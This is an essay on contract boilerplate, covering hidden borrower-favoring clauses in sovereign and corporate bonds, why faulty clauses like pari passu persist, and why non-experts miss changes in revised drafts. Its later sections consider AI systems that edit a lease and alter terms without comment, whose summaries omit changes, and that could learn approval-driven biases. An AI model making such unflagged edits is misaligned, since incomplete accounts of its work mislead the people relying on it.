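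The innovation errors fit the theory less well. From about 2003, many government bonds included *collective action clauses*, which let a large majority of bondholders accept new terms on behalf of everyone. A related clause lets a majority cancel a minority's demand for immediate repayment while negotiations continue. But in some bonds, the majority can do this only after the default has been "cured, remedied or waived". A country that needs to negotiate usually can't cure its default, so the condition can defeat the purpose of the clause.

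The researchers expected such errors to fade fairly quickly as the new clauses became standard, but this one was still in 86% of the recent contracts. Italy's contracts included it in 2005, and Italy had removed it by 2019, again without changing lawyers.

Poorer countries' contracts had an average of 3.0 subversive accretions, compared with 1.6 for richer countries. The gap was still about one clause after the researchers allowed for the governing law and the use of prominent law firms. This fits the idea that countries with a higher risk of default value these clauses more. But contracts in which a prominent firm represented the country had no more of them than others, which doesn't fit well with the theory that expert lawyers are responsible for them. The researchers suggest that much of the wording entered the contracts before 2020, possibly under different lawyers.

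They describe the whole comparison as preliminary. Two samples about 30 years apart can show that a clause spread, but not who introduced it or why. Finding that out would require a fuller series of contracts for each country. They also have preliminary evidence that bond prices moved after the *Financial Times* published articles about particular landmines, which suggests many investors had not known about them.

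### Russia's bonds

If clauses that favor the borrower appear because nobody protects the investors, there should be more of them when the borrower controls both sides of the deal. Russia came close to this after 2014, when sanctions made it hard to hire Western banks and it turned to VTB, a bank it owned, as its main underwriter. One lawyer told Scott, Choi and Gulati (2023) that everyone involved in these deals was effectively working for Russia. Their paper, *Contractual Howlers*, found about 16 flaws in Russia's bonds, compared with an average of about nine elsewhere.

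Some of the wording was clearly deliberate. Several bonds let Russia pay in rubles if "for reasons beyond its control" it could not pay in dollars or certain other Western currencies. The drafters wrote this with sanctions in mind. Investors could still argue that Russia controlled the cause of the later sanctions, because it chose to invade Ukraine in 2022.

It is less clear whether the wording of the voting rules was deliberate or a mistake. Bondholders have to approve a cut in what they are owed, and bonds that the borrower controls usually don't count in the vote. Under Russia's 2018 contract, they do count if the holder has "autonomy of decision" under "applicable law, rules or regulations". Russia could therefore make the bonds held by a state-owned bank count by passing a law that declares the bank independent. This may have been a deliberate trap, but a careless drafter could also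 have copied the reference to applicable law from a company's contract, where it would be reasonable because a company cannot pass laws.

The 2018 contract also lists *events of default*, such as stopping payment, which normally allow investors to demand early repayment. In this contract, only the last item on the list allows them to do so. This helps Russia too, but the researchers think it was probably a mistake, because there is little point in listing events that have no effect and they found this structure in no other bond. They cannot rule out that a clever drafter did it deliberately.

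The same contract had an overbroad pari passu clause, which covered "any other unsecured and unsubordinated obligations" and so exposed Russia to extra claims. The error survived even though nobody was effectively representing the other side. Control over the drafting made it easier to include favorable wording, but did not ensure that someone had thought about every word.

### Deliberate changes that were not meant as a trick

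Some corporate bonds contain a smaller edit with an apparently obvious motive. Bonds usually stop a company from paying its owners once "a Default or Event of Default" has occurred. *Contracts of Inattention* (Kahan and Gulati, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) discusses bonds of companies owned by private equity firms in which that phrase was shortened to "an Event of Default".

A missed interest payment is a default immediately, but it becomes an event of default only after a 30-day grace period. Suppose a company misses a payment on June 1. The usual wording bars it from paying its owners a dividend on June 15, but the edited wording allows the dividend, and the company may have little cash left when the grace period ends on July 1. Bondholders missed the edit in several deals before they noticed it and objected.

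Private Debt Investor's *How cash can leak out, even in default* quotes a market source who thinks that letting owners take dividends during a default "can only mean one thing": they want to get money out before a collapse. That may be right, but a drafter who didn't know about the grace period could also have cut "Default or" because it seemed redundant. Kahan and Gulati leave open whether the lawyers were being devious.

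Their other example involves changes that lawyers made on purpose. In the *Cash America* case of November 2016, a federal court in New York held that a company owed investors the early redemption price, which was higher than the bonds' face value, because it had voluntarily broken a promise in its bond contract. Lawyers for issuers and underwriters thought the court had misread the contract. Within months, they had added wording to more than a dozen new bonds to reverse the ruling's effect.

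The lawyers did not alert investors, because they believed they were restoring the original meaning. Investors disagreed because, in their experience, companies that wanted to escape a promise paid extra to do so, and the new wording put that money at risk. After the research firm Covenant Review warned about the change, investors refused to buy bonds with the new wording, and by March 2017 the lawyers had stopped trying to add it.

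The lawyers on both sides apparently thought they were correcting a mistake. To an observer who saw only the contracts, the change looks like a strategy, because the same specific edit appeared in many deals, helped the borrower, and was never pointed out to investors. The published article, *Contracts of Inattention* (2021), attributes such conflicts to a gap between what lawyers and market participants think a provision means. A drafter can therefore change what a contract does, on purpose and in good faith, without the agreement of the people it affects.

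### What a pattern of changes can reveal

A bondholder loses the same amount whether a harmful edit was accidental or deliberate, but whether the drafter intended it affects where to look for other changes. A careless drafter's other errors could be anywhere and favor either side, while a strategic drafter's are more likely to be in clauses that matter to the client.

A single edit could often be either an error or a deliberate change. A standard tax clause makes payments subject to the laws "in the place of payment". Some bonds omit those words, which may allow the borrower to invoke its own laws against investors. The final text would be the same whether a government lawyer deleted the words on purpose or an associate left them out while retyping the clause.

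Several edits that favor the same side are stronger evidence of intent than a single edit. If ten independent accidents were each equally likely to help the borrower or the investors, the chance that all ten would help the borrower is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Specific wording also suggests intent, since it is much easier to drop five words by accident than to add a sentence naming the borrower as the judge of its own changes.

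The calculation depends on the accidents being independent. If ten contracts contain the same error because their drafters copied one template, they are evidence of only one accident.

It also assumes that people correct errors evenly. Suppose drafters make 100 accidental errors, of which 50 help the borrower and 50 hurt it. The borrower's lawyers remove 40 of the harmful ones, but the investors' side removes only 10 of the helpful ones. Of the 50 errors that remain, 40 (80%) help the borrower, even though nobody made any of them on purpose. An AI system trained to win approval could develop a similar imbalance if its users objected only to errors that hurt them.

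In *Contractual Howlers*, Scott and colleagues estimate that 70% to 80% of the flaws favor the borrower, and one of their interviewees guessed that about 80% were inadvertent. Both figures could be right if errors that favor the borrower are less likely to be corrected. In *Contractual Landmines*, Scott and colleagues concede that some of the clauses they call subversive accretions may be errors that specialists had no incentive to remove. Selective correction, with little deliberate insertion, could therefore largely explain both the rise of those clauses and the decline of periodic errors.

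It isn't always clear whom a clause favors, either. Many bonds state that the government may buy back its own debt, which it could do anyway. A government might cite this clause as permission to drive down the price with bad news and then buy. But an investor whose contract lacks the clause might argue that the omission forbids buybacks.

Specific wording is a good clue to how a clause began but a poor clue to why a particular contract includes it. The exception for "authorization and execution" appeared in 8% of the early sample and 34% of the recent one. The lawyer who explained it as a compromise worried that such wording sometimes ends up in deals that don't need it. Even if the person who first negotiated the exception chose every word carefully, someone who copied it years later may not have read it.

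## Why faulty clauses stay in use

*Ossification* occurs when a clause stays in use even though its users know it is faulty or no longer know what it means. This seems to contradict the evidence on mutation, since lawyers altered the pari passu clause for decades, often without meaning to change anything. But after a New York court ruled in December 2011 that one of those alterations had an expensive meaning, governments took almost three years to begin correcting it in large numbers.

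Wording can change by accident even while faulty clauses stay in use, because accidental edits escape the scrutiny that corrections receive. An associate who adds "in right of payment" while tidying a draft doesn't have to ask permission, because nobody notices the change. A lawyer who wants to remove those words has to raise the matter with the client, the bank selling the bonds and the bank's lawyers, and someone will ask what was wrong with the earlier deals.

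Small wording changes also make faulty clauses harder to correct. When several variants are in use, there is no single text to fix, and people who don't know what a clause is for can't easily say how it should read.

### The value of using what others use

A standard clause has advantages unrelated to its content. Kahan and Klausner (1996), in *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting*, divide them into two kinds. *Learning benefits* come from past use: the wording is quick to copy, earlier users have found its errors, courts have interpreted it, and investors recognize it. *Network benefits* come from other people using the same clause now and in the future, which means more lawyers know it and there are more new rulings on what it covers.

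Suppose 50 governments use a faulty clause. By itself, the clause is worth 1 unit to each of them and a corrected clause would be worth 3. Either clause is worth another 0.1 for each other government that uses the same wording. A government that keeps the faulty clause along with the other 49 gets 1 + 4.9 = 5.9 units, while one that switches alone gets only 3. Each would get 7.9 if all 50 switched, but no government gains by switching first. Switching becomes worthwhile once 15 others have done it, and the rest then have a reason to follow quickly.

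Kahan and Klausner conclude that market forces can't be relied on to produce the best clause. A standard term may have become obsolete, may have been poor from the start, or may suit only some users. Kahan and Klausner offer this as a hypothesis and do not estimate how often it happens.

They add that a lawyer's own interests can favor the standard term. Clients can rarely judge a draft when they receive it, so they judge the lawyer by how the contract turns out. A tailored clause might be better for the client on average but carry a small risk of spectacular failure. An investor can spread such risks over many companies, but a single failure could damage a lawyer's career, so the lawyer may prefer the wording everyone else uses.

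### The risk of moving first

The bank that underwrites a bond expects to own it for a few hours before selling it to investors. Buchheit (2017), in *Boilerplate, Contract Interpretation and Pari Passu*, writes that underwriters' greatest fear is that investors will demand extra interest for unusual wording in a standard clause. They also know they must point out any important departure in the sale documents, so a deliberate correction draws attention in a way that an accidental edit does not.

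Even a small rise in the interest rate can outweigh the benefit of repairing a clause. In an invented example, a government borrows $1 billion for ten years, and investors ask for an extra 0.05 percentage points because the repaired clause looks odd. The extra interest is $500,000 a year, or $5 million in total. If the old clause has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million loss, its expected cost is only $1 million, so keeping it is cheaper. If every government made the change at once, the new wording would no longer look odd and the extra interest should disappear.

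Officials seem to think this way. *If Boilerplate Could Talk* (2019) draws on interviews with more than 100 officials responsible for the bond contracts of 28 countries. When they could describe a term as "market standard", its content often seemed secondary to them. Investors also focused on whether terms were standard and showed limited interest in their substance. Investors who do not read a clause will not charge for it, so the penalty may be smaller than officials fear, but an official can only find that out by taking the risk.

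A law firm with many clients can reduce the risk by assuring each that the others will follow. *Variation in Boilerplate* (Gulati et al.) found that before October 2014, governments represented by one of the three busiest firms were about six times as likely at any given time to add an explanation of the clause or a warning about it. The difference largely disappeared when the researchers controlled for whether the government was in Latin America, where countries share a handful of New York firms and had coordinated an earlier reform. Too few governments made such changes for the data to separate the firms' influence from the region's.

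### Doubt about old contracts

A government usually has many older bonds outstanding when it sells a new one. Suppose it owes $20 billion on bonds with the payment wording and issues another $1 billion with an added sentence saying that the clause does not require proportional payments. A holdout who owns an old bond can argue that the government would not have added the sentence unless the old clause did require them. The sentence meant to protect the government on the new bonds may therefore weaken its position on the old ones.

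This danger is greatest when nobody knows what the clause means. One revised contract adds little if courts already have plenty of evidence about a term's meaning, but it may become the most important evidence in the case if they have almost none. This helps explain why only four governments changed the core wording before October 2014, while others added explanations or risk warnings.

A court could also draw the opposite conclusion from a revision. Buchheit argues that the later changes to the clause remove any doubt that the market had always rejected the broad reading. His firm represented Argentina, and a holdout's lawyer would presumably call the same changes an admission that the old wording supported that reading. A drafter can't know in advance which argument a judge will accept.

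### Waiting for the courts

If a court makes a mistake, a higher court may correct it, and then nobody has to change the contract. In 2000, a Brussels court accepted the broad reading of the pari passu clause in a case against Peru, after a law professor, Andreas Lowenfeld, supported it in a declaration that cited no authority. Bond lawyers were alarmed but expected more important courts to disagree.

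After the 2011 ruling, drafters waited again. The appeals court upheld the decision in October 2012, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2014. Each stage gave them another reason to wait, because new wording might turn out to be unnecessary or aimed at the wrong problem.

Those who waited were partly right. In December 2016 the original trial court held that failing to pay defaulted debt while paying other creditors does not by itself break the promise of equal rank. Clifford Chance's *Sovereign pari passu clauses* (2017) concluded that a breach now seemed to require worse conduct that in substance gave the bonds a lower rank. But the 2016 decision came five years after the first ruling, and by then Argentina had already settled with the main holdouts.

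### People who will have left

A faulty clause in a ten-year government bond may cause trouble in the eighth year, under a different government. By then the official who approved the bond and the bankers have probably moved on. The official wanted to raise money and the bankers wanted to earn fees, so delaying the deal to fix an obscure clause would have had an immediate downside for both. Choi, Scott and Gulati (2020), in *Revising Boilerplate*, describe such short-sightedness among lawyers and investment bankers as one explanation for why poor terms persist in many kinds of commercial contract.

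This may be why governments that had recently defaulted were more willing than others to add explanations or warnings. They tended to employ restructuring specialists, who could expect to handle the next crisis too. But these governments also faced a higher risk of another default and had few old bonds left to worry about, so the specialists may not have been the reason.

### The black hole study

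*The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (Choi, Gulati and Scott, 2017) argues that some clauses are especially hard to correct. It calls a clause a *contractual black hole* if repetition and added jargon have left it without meaning, so that random variations in its wording appear and persist. The paper's main example is the pari passu clause.

After the 2011 ruling, meaningful revisions to the standard clause did not begin to appear until late 2014, and governments meanwhile issued trillions of dollars of bonds with the uncorrected term. Under traditional contract theory, a mistaken ruling does limited harm because parties promptly rewrite the clause to exclude the mistaken reading. This should have been an easy case for the theory, since the ruling threatened a multitrillion-dollar market whose participants had expert lawyers, and the repair required deleting or explaining a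 few lines.

Some of the bonds in those trillions used variants that the ruling did not directly interpret. The wording that lost in court remained common, however, and was no rarer in 2014 than in 2011.

Choi and colleagues attribute the delay partly to the loss of meaning. When nobody knows what a clause is supposed to do, people have no agreed way to judge whether a new draft does it, and each proposed repair can start an argument about the clause's purpose. The theory is plausible, but the delay alone does not establish it, because the other obstacles could also slow the repair of a clause that everyone understood.

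*Boiling Down Boilerplate in M&A Agreements* (Anderson and Manns, 2019) presents the drift of copied paragraphs in merger agreements as support for the theory, but a change in wording does not show that users have lost the meaning.

### The meetings of October 2014

Three gatherings in October 2014 addressed the clause. Leading lawyers from New York and London met at Columbia Law School to discuss why nobody had revised it. At the annual meetings of the World Bank and the IMF, government debt managers attended sessions on the need for reform. A small group of elite lawyers met at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to agree on a common plan.

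The Columbia meeting went so badly that wholesale revision seemed unlikely in the near term. A few weeks later, many of the same people met at the Federal Reserve and were willing to cooperate. They had probably learned little more about the clause, but a public authority had now convened them. Each firm could also see that its competitors were prepared to act, which reduced the risk of going first.

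The meetings were one of several new developments. The Supreme Court had ended Argentina's appeal in June, and the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, had published a model clause in August. Jones Day's *EuroResource* (2014) reports that the IMF proposed changes to both the pari passu clause and collective action clauses on October 6. Because so much happened within five months, the timing can't show how much the meetings contributed.

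Bernstein cites a finding by Choi and colleagues that bonds from state-owned companies and similar borrowers did not get any of the reform's revisions.

### A longer clause that changed sooner

After the Brussels ruling of 2000, drafters could respond by revising the pari passu clause, which had given holdouts their leverage, or by making it harder to hold out. New York-law bonds then generally required every bondholder to agree before a country could change the payment terms. A collective action clause would instead let a majority, typically 75%, bind the rest.

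The market chose the second repair, although it required pages of voting rules instead of a few lines. It was also incomplete, because a fund that bought just over 25% of a bond could still block a deal. That stake in a $400 million bond trading at 30 cents on the dollar would cost about $30 million. Greece and Ukraine later faced holdouts with blocking positions.

*Variation in Boilerplate* says agreement on collective action clauses took roughly two and a half years, from late 2001 to mid-2003, although those dates are less than two years apart. The researchers think this reform was faster because people understood the voting clause. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, and it depends heavily on the starting date used.

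| Clause | Starting point | Turning point | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective action | Kazakhstan's bond with a 75% threshold, 1997 | Mid-2003 | About 6 years |
| Collective action | Brussels ruling, September 2000 | Mid-2003 | Under 3 years |
| Pari passu | Brussels ruling, September 2000 | October 2014 | 14 years |
| Pari passu | New York ruling, December 2011 | October 2014 | Under 3 years |

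One reform took far longer to start than the other if both are measured from the 2000 ruling. But if the New York ruling was the first one the market took seriously, the two reforms took about the same time to start.

*Public Symbol in Private Contract* (Gelpern and Gulati) also casts doubt on the idea that understanding led to the change in clauses. Kazakhstan's 1997 bond attracted almost no attention or imitators, while Mexico's similar bond in February 2003 made international news and other countries followed. In more than 100 interviews about the change, many participants were unsure how the new clauses would work in a crisis, and few considered them an effective response to one. Participants had often supported the reform for other reasons, such as gaining political favor or showing commitment to a new approach.

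Official attention explains the speed at least as well. Finance ministers of the leading economies had promoted collective action clauses in summit statements for years, but nobody of comparable standing had campaigned for a new pari passu clause before 2014. The early adopters told Gelpern and Gulati that, even with this support, they had worried about paying a penalty.

### Bernstein's criticism

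Bernstein accepts that black holes may exist but doubts that a court could recognize one. Many clauses look meaningless for ordinary reasons. In some industries, for example, private arbitrators settle most disputes and their decisions stay confidential, so the meaning of a term can fade without anyone being careless. Until the 2000s, only about 5% of government defaults led to lawsuits, so lawyers may have been sensible to spend little time on the pari passu clause.

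Choi and colleagues want courts to stop asking what the parties intended once a party proves that a clause is a "black hole", meaning that it has lost its meaning. The court would then use other principles to decide the case. Bernstein replies that much of the necessary evidence would be unavailable or too expensive. Choi and colleagues relied on years of data about how the market reacted to the ruling, and no judge could have had that data when making the ruling.

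Even if a holdout and a government both know that a clause is meaningless, they might not say so in court. Each can offer a reading that would win the case, and each prefers some chance of winning on that reading to an unpredictable decision by the court. Both will therefore insist that the clause has a clear meaning. In the Argentina case, each side did argue for a particular meaning.

Bernstein also questions whether correction will always be slow. The American textile industry took 18 years to write its first trading rules but later revised them much more quickly. Silk traders needed seven years for their first rules, about one year for an amendment in 1921, and months for another in 1924. The grain trade has amended its rules 77 times, usually with little conflict. On this view, the bond market was slow because its participants had little practice, and the progress between the Columbia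 and Federal Reserve meetings may be a sign that they are learning.

Choi and colleagues have partly accepted this. In a passage that Bernstein quotes, they say the IMF and similar bodies may be better able than courts to solve these problems as those bodies gain experience. They still criticize the Argentina ruling. Bernstein thinks it might do some good, because lawyers have a reason to stop making pointless edits if judges attach large consequences to small differences in wording.

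The trade associations are encouraging examples, but their members dealt with one another repeatedly, and they had committees responsible for the rules. Drahozal makes a similar point about the institutions that maintain standard arbitration clauses. These cases suggest that participants in a market can learn to correct their contracts if they have such an institution, but they are weaker evidence about markets without one.

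### Sensible reasons to leave a fault alone

Slow change can also be rational when nobody can calculate what a change is worth. For *Precedent Terms*, Buccola and Hoffman interviewed arrangers, borrowers and investors in the market for loans to heavily indebted companies. One common term limits how much more interest a borrower can pay on later loans before it must raise the rate on the original one. Raising the limit from 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points clearly hurts the original lenders, but no one can say by how much, so the parties can't trade it for a lower price.

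The two sides in a negotiation argue from recent deals, and whoever wants to depart from those deals has to justify it. This keeps either side from reopening every term and helps them finish. It also keeps faulty terms in use, because a bad term in last month's contract becomes the starting point for this month's. Some lawyers who represent borrowers admit privately that the terms they obtain are too generous to their own clients.

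A clause may also survive because people like what it expresses. Gelpern and Gulati, in *Feel-Good Formalism*, describe bonds that developing countries gave to banks from 1990 in exchange for bad loans. The countries promised never even to ask for another restructuring, which one borrower's representative called "the most fatuous thing ever to have been put into an agreement". The banks were angry about their losses and wanted the promise in writing. The borrowers agreed because they thought it would do them no harm. The promise did not stop Ecuador from defaulting in 1999. Removing such a clause to tidy the contract could offend a lender without improving anything.

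These reasons justify leaving a fault alone only from the decision-makers' point of view. A government may be acting sensibly when it keeps a faulty clause to avoid a $5 million penalty, but if the clause later helps to block a restructuring, the country's citizens and the creditors who accepted the deal bear much of the cost.

### What a correction needs

After 2011, people in the bond market could not easily have missed the problem. *Variation in Boilerplate* reports that the *Financial Times* alone covered the Argentina case in more than a hundred articles and blog posts. The publicity exposed the fault but did not make anyone responsible for fixing it. The landmines that Scott and colleagues found can also stay in use after they are discovered, for the same reason.

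The grain trade has a process for fixing faulty rules. When an arbitrator at the National Grain and Feed Association finds that a rule is unclear or works badly, the arbitrator applies it as written and recommends that the rules committee consider revising it. The committee usually revises the rule. This works because arbitrators know whom to tell about a fault, and the committee has the authority to fix it.

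A faulty clause is also easier to replace when there is a trusted earlier version. Governments converged on "Rank Equally", the oldest form of the pari passu clause, without having to settle every argument about what the later variants meant. The negative pledge clause has no suitable earlier version to return to, because the earlier one came from corporate contracts and was unsuitable for countries from the start.

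Someone needs a reason to fix a faulty clause before the contract is signed. The IMF's 2014 proposals for new wording did not apply to existing bonds, so a 30-year bond sold in 2013 could keep the old wording until 2043 unless its holders agreed to change it.

A tenant who notices the words "as the landlord determines" in the third draft of a lease faces a smaller version of this problem. The landlord has to agree to remove the words, and the tenant needs the baseline to show what they had both accepted. The tenant also has to care enough about a $1,500 deposit to risk an awkward conversation with the landlord just before getting the keys.

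## Why non-expert readers miss or misread changes

To challenge a harmful edit, a reader has to open the draft, notice that a sentence has changed, understand what the change does, and object. Some readers fail at each stage. If 80% of the readers who reached each stage got through it, 41% (0.8⁴) would challenge the edit. At 50% per stage, about 6% would. Researchers have studied the stages separately, with different people and documents, so nobody can yet multiply real rates this way.

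### Opening the document

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) tracked the web browsing of 45,091 households for a month, including visits to the sites of 66 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the license agreement for at least a second. Bakos and colleagues found the same rate in the published version (2014), which covered 90 companies. Most of those who opened a license read at most a small part of it. Because opening a license takes almost no effort, they concluded that the obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding it.

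The software company PC Pitstop once offered a reward in its license to users who read that far. Ayres and Schwartz (2014) report in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* that four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000.

A tenant is much more likely to open a revised lease than a software license, because the tenant asked for the revision, the text is already on the screen, and the landlord may agree to change it. The tenant may still not read all of it, and a summary may make full reading less likely. *Experimental Evidence of the Relationship between Reading the Fine Print and Performance* (Eigen, 2012) reports an online experiment in which people spent almost three times as long on a contract when they got less information about the deal from outside it. AI systems often return a revised document with a short summary of the changes. People who read only the summary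 will miss any change it leaves out.

### Noticing a difference

Psychologists study this stage by showing people a short text twice, sometimes with one word altered, and asking what changed. In *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations*, Sturt, Sanford and colleagues (2004) used this method in two experiments and concluded that readers don't always take in the full meaning of a word. How much they take in depends on *focus*, which is the part of the sentence that the wording presents as the main point.

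Many people who hear that Moses took two of each animal onto the ark don't notice that the name should be Noah. They are much more likely to notice if the sentence begins "It was Moses who", which puts the name in focus.

The harmful edits to the deposit clause are all outside the sentence's focus. The sentence is mainly about the landlord returning the deposit within 30 days, so "of the landlord's inspection" looks like a detail about timing. More readers would probably notice "It is the landlord's inspection that starts the 30 days", which would have the same effect.

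Changes between words with similar meanings are also harder to spot. In an experiment in Bohan and Filik's *Perspective effects during reading*, participants read stories from the point of view of one of two characters. They caught more changes to words that mattered to their character, and more changes when the new word was distant in meaning than when it was close. Taking a character's point of view gave them no special advantage with the close changes. A tenant may therefore read the deposit clause more carefully than the insurance clause and still find a change from "immediately" to "promptly" harder to spot than one from "immediately" to "annually".

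In *Depth of lexical-semantic processing and sentential load*, Sanford, Sanford and colleagues applied the method to sentences that place a heavier load on the reader. Research of this kind has found that whether readers notice a change depends on the sentence's complexity as well as its focus. This is a concern for legal documents, whose sentences are often complex.

We can't estimate from these experiments how often people would notice changes in a lease. When the sentences are short and in their own language, participants sometimes catch nearly every change, but they know that a word may have changed, and they see the second version soon after the first. A tenant may read two twelve-page drafts a week apart without suspecting that anything outside the requested edits is different.

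Research on vision suggests that people can look straight at something and still miss a change to it. *Change blindness* is difficulty noticing a change that happens while something briefly interrupts the view. *The hazards of perception* describes an experiment in which a pedestrian was talking to a stranger when workmen carried a door between them and another person took the stranger's place. Only half of the pedestrians noticed. In experiments with recordings of a computer screen, *Are failures to look, to represent, or to learn associated with change blindness* found that viewers missed many changes even though their eyes had rested on the right spot both before and after. Reading a clause is different from watching a video, so this is only an analogy, but a tenant who remembers looking at the deposit clause in both drafts may still have missed a change to it.

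A *redline*, which shows the words inserted and deleted between two versions, removes most of the difficulty of spotting changes. The reader still has to work out how those changes affect the document's meaning.

### Understanding the text

Contracts are hard to read partly because of how lawyers build sentences. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022), in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, compared contracts with nine other kinds of English in a collection of about 10 million words. Contracts used rare jargon, passive verbs and *center-embedded* clauses, which interrupt another clause, far more often. For instance, the invented sentence "The landlord, if the tenant, having given the notice that clause 9 requires, has left, must return the deposit" can be written more plainly as "The landlord must return the deposit if the tenant has left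 and gave the notice that clause 9 requires."

In two experiments, 184 people understood and remembered less of a passage when it had features of legalese such as center-embedding, which seems to reduce recall the most. Researchers later gave the same kind of test to 105 US attorneys, according to Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don't Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*. MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* gives approximate results for both groups.

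| Readers | Recall of the legalese version | Recall of the plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Non-lawyers | 38% | 45–50% |
| Lawyers | 45% | Over 50% |

Non-lawyers given plain wording did at least as well as lawyers given legalese, which is a good reason to ask an AI system for a clearer lease. A separate group of lawyers rated the plain versions as equally enforceable, so lawyers don't seem to think the difficult wording is necessary.

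But even with the plain versions, non-lawyers recalled no more than half of what they had read. The test used unfamiliar passages, and a tenant would presumably have a better memory of a clause they had negotiated. Still, someone who checks a new draft from memory is relying on a very incomplete memory of the baseline.

Adams, the drafting specialist who wants lawyers to drop "best efforts", doubts that the passages were typical. In *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, he points out that one of them used "inter se", which appeared in only 21 contracts filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days. That passage also had none of the common phrases that cause disputes, such as "indemnify and hold harmless". The researchers could hardly have included such phrases, because a plain version might have meant something different.

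This criticism matters for delegated drafting because the experiments tested whether people could take in what a passage says, and foreseeing its effects is harder. The three edits to the deposit clause contain no difficult words or embedded clauses, but a tenant could recite draft 3 from memory and still miss what it allows.

### Objecting to what the text says

People who discover an unwelcome term after signing a contract often assume they are bound by it. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) describes a car buyer named William, whose salesman promises a payment plan with no fees. William signs the contract without reading it, and it imposes a $2.99 fee on every payment. The researchers presented this case to 57 lay people and 57 students and alumni of Harvard and Yale law schools.

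Among the lay people, 84% expected a court to make William pay, compared with 51% of the legally trained group. Lay people were also more likely to say he had consented to the fee (62% against 38%). Few people in either group thought it would be fair to charge him, so the lay participants mostly expected the law to enforce a fee they considered unfair.

In another experiment, about 100 people read a similar story and wrote down what they would do. When the contract disclosed the fee, 73% said they would simply pay it, compared with only 15% when the salesman told the same lie but the contract didn't mention a fee. The unread sentence discouraged people both from complaining to the manager and from suing.

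A further experiment included a case without the lie, in which the consumer simply assumed there would be no fee. For a phone plan, participants rated how obligated the consumer was to pay on a scale from 1 to 7. When the fee was in the contract, the average was 4.8 without the lie and 4.9 with it. When the seller had lied and the contract did not mention a fee, the average was 2.1. A clause that an AI system has altered without comment most resembles the case with no lie, in which about two-thirds of participants would have given up.

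Telling people about the law made a large difference. In the last experiment, some participants learned that William's state might let him out of a contract if he had relied on a deceptive statement, even if the written terms contradicted it.

| What participants read | Would take some action | Would take legal action | Would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller lied; the contract disclosed the fee | 38% | 15% | 65% |
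| The same, plus information about the law | 68% | 52% | 26% |
| The seller lied; the contract was silent | 74% | 45% | 30% |

Participants were responding to an imaginary situation, and Furth-Matzkin and Sommers suspect that people overstate their willingness to act. Participants also received the legal information just when they needed it, which rarely happens to real tenants.

Wilkinson-Ryan (2025), in *The Psychology of Misleadingness*, found that people can blame the customer while condemning the seller. Each of 1,501 Americans read about one of three advertisements. In one, a bank offers a "No Fee Checking Account" with a small note that terms and conditions apply. A customer deposits $437, and the bank charges him $9 because his balance is under $500. Of the people who read this version, 85% called the advertisement misleading and 79% wanted the state to ban it. But 61% blamed the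 customer, and only 25% thought he should have a legal way out.

People were more sympathetic to customers when the small print contradicted a price. About 80% or more thought that the bank and insurance customers had agreed to the disputed terms. For a refrigerator advertised at $499 that cost $623, the share fell to 52% when the small print gave the higher price and 39% when it said only that the price might vary. Wilkinson-Ryan suggests that people may regard prices as special, although the stories differed in other ways. If so, a tenant may protest on finding that a new draft has raised the rent, but blame themselves for missing a new condition on the deposit.

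### Judging what an AI system wrote

A reader who can't judge a text directly may judge it by how it sounds. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States. Participants saw a question, a model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. Most lacked the expertise to answer the harder questions alone, which put them in a similar position to a non-expert overseeing the drafting of a lease.

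Participants overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People who rely on an AI system's account of its own edits may be misled in the same way. Three paragraphs on why a new deposit clause is clearer may reassure them more than one sentence would, without being more reliable.

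The size of the overestimate may not carry over to ordinary use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone used to a model that is usually right would guess too high. The models are also old, and include GPT-3.5 and a version of GPT-4o.

Plain, smooth wording can also raise trust. *From complexity to clarity*, a paper on AI summaries of science, reviews evidence that people generally prefer simple words and rate scientists who use them as more intelligent. A plainer lease is easier for the tenant to understand, but it may also feel more trustworthy than the original, even where the AI system has changed the terms.

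A general warning seems to do little. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, people who learned that AI tends to distort opinions did not reliably edit its text more often. Steyvers and colleagues had more success with wording tied to a particular answer. They had the models write explanations that opened by expressing low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the probability the model had internally assigned to its answer, participants were better at estimating accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones. According to UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers thinks developers could train AI tools to write such explanations.

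This would help with edits only if the model were unsure about the harmful ones. A model that deletes "caused by the tenant" because the words look redundant may be very confident that the new sentence is better. Steyvers and colleagues used factual questions, so their results don't show whether a model is less confident when its edit changes the meaning of a clause.

Ayres and Schwartz propose a different kind of targeted warning for consumer contracts. A seller could enforce an unfavorable, unexpected term only if it appeared in a standard warning box. Because people have limited attention, the box would leave out terms that meet buyers' expectations and list the rest in order of importance. A box like this would probably help a tenant more than a redline with 200 marks, but someone would first have to know which of the 200 changes the tenant would not expect.

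### What a signature does

Under the *duty to read*, courts generally hold people to what they sign, whether or not they read it. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers based one of their stories on *Davis v. G.N. Mortgage*, a 2005 case in which a loan officer told borrowers that the penalty for early repayment lasted two years, although it was five years in the contract. The court ruled against the borrowers because they had a chance to read the documents and so could not rely on what the officer told them. The lay participants who expected courts to enforce the written terms were too pessimistic about the law in general, but they would have been right about this case.

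The main exceptions are fraud and mistake. Either may allow *rescission*, which cancels the contract, or *reformation*, in which a court rewrites the document to match what the parties agreed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *216. Reformation* describes reformation as available when a document fails to express the agreement because one side committed fraud and the other was mistaken.

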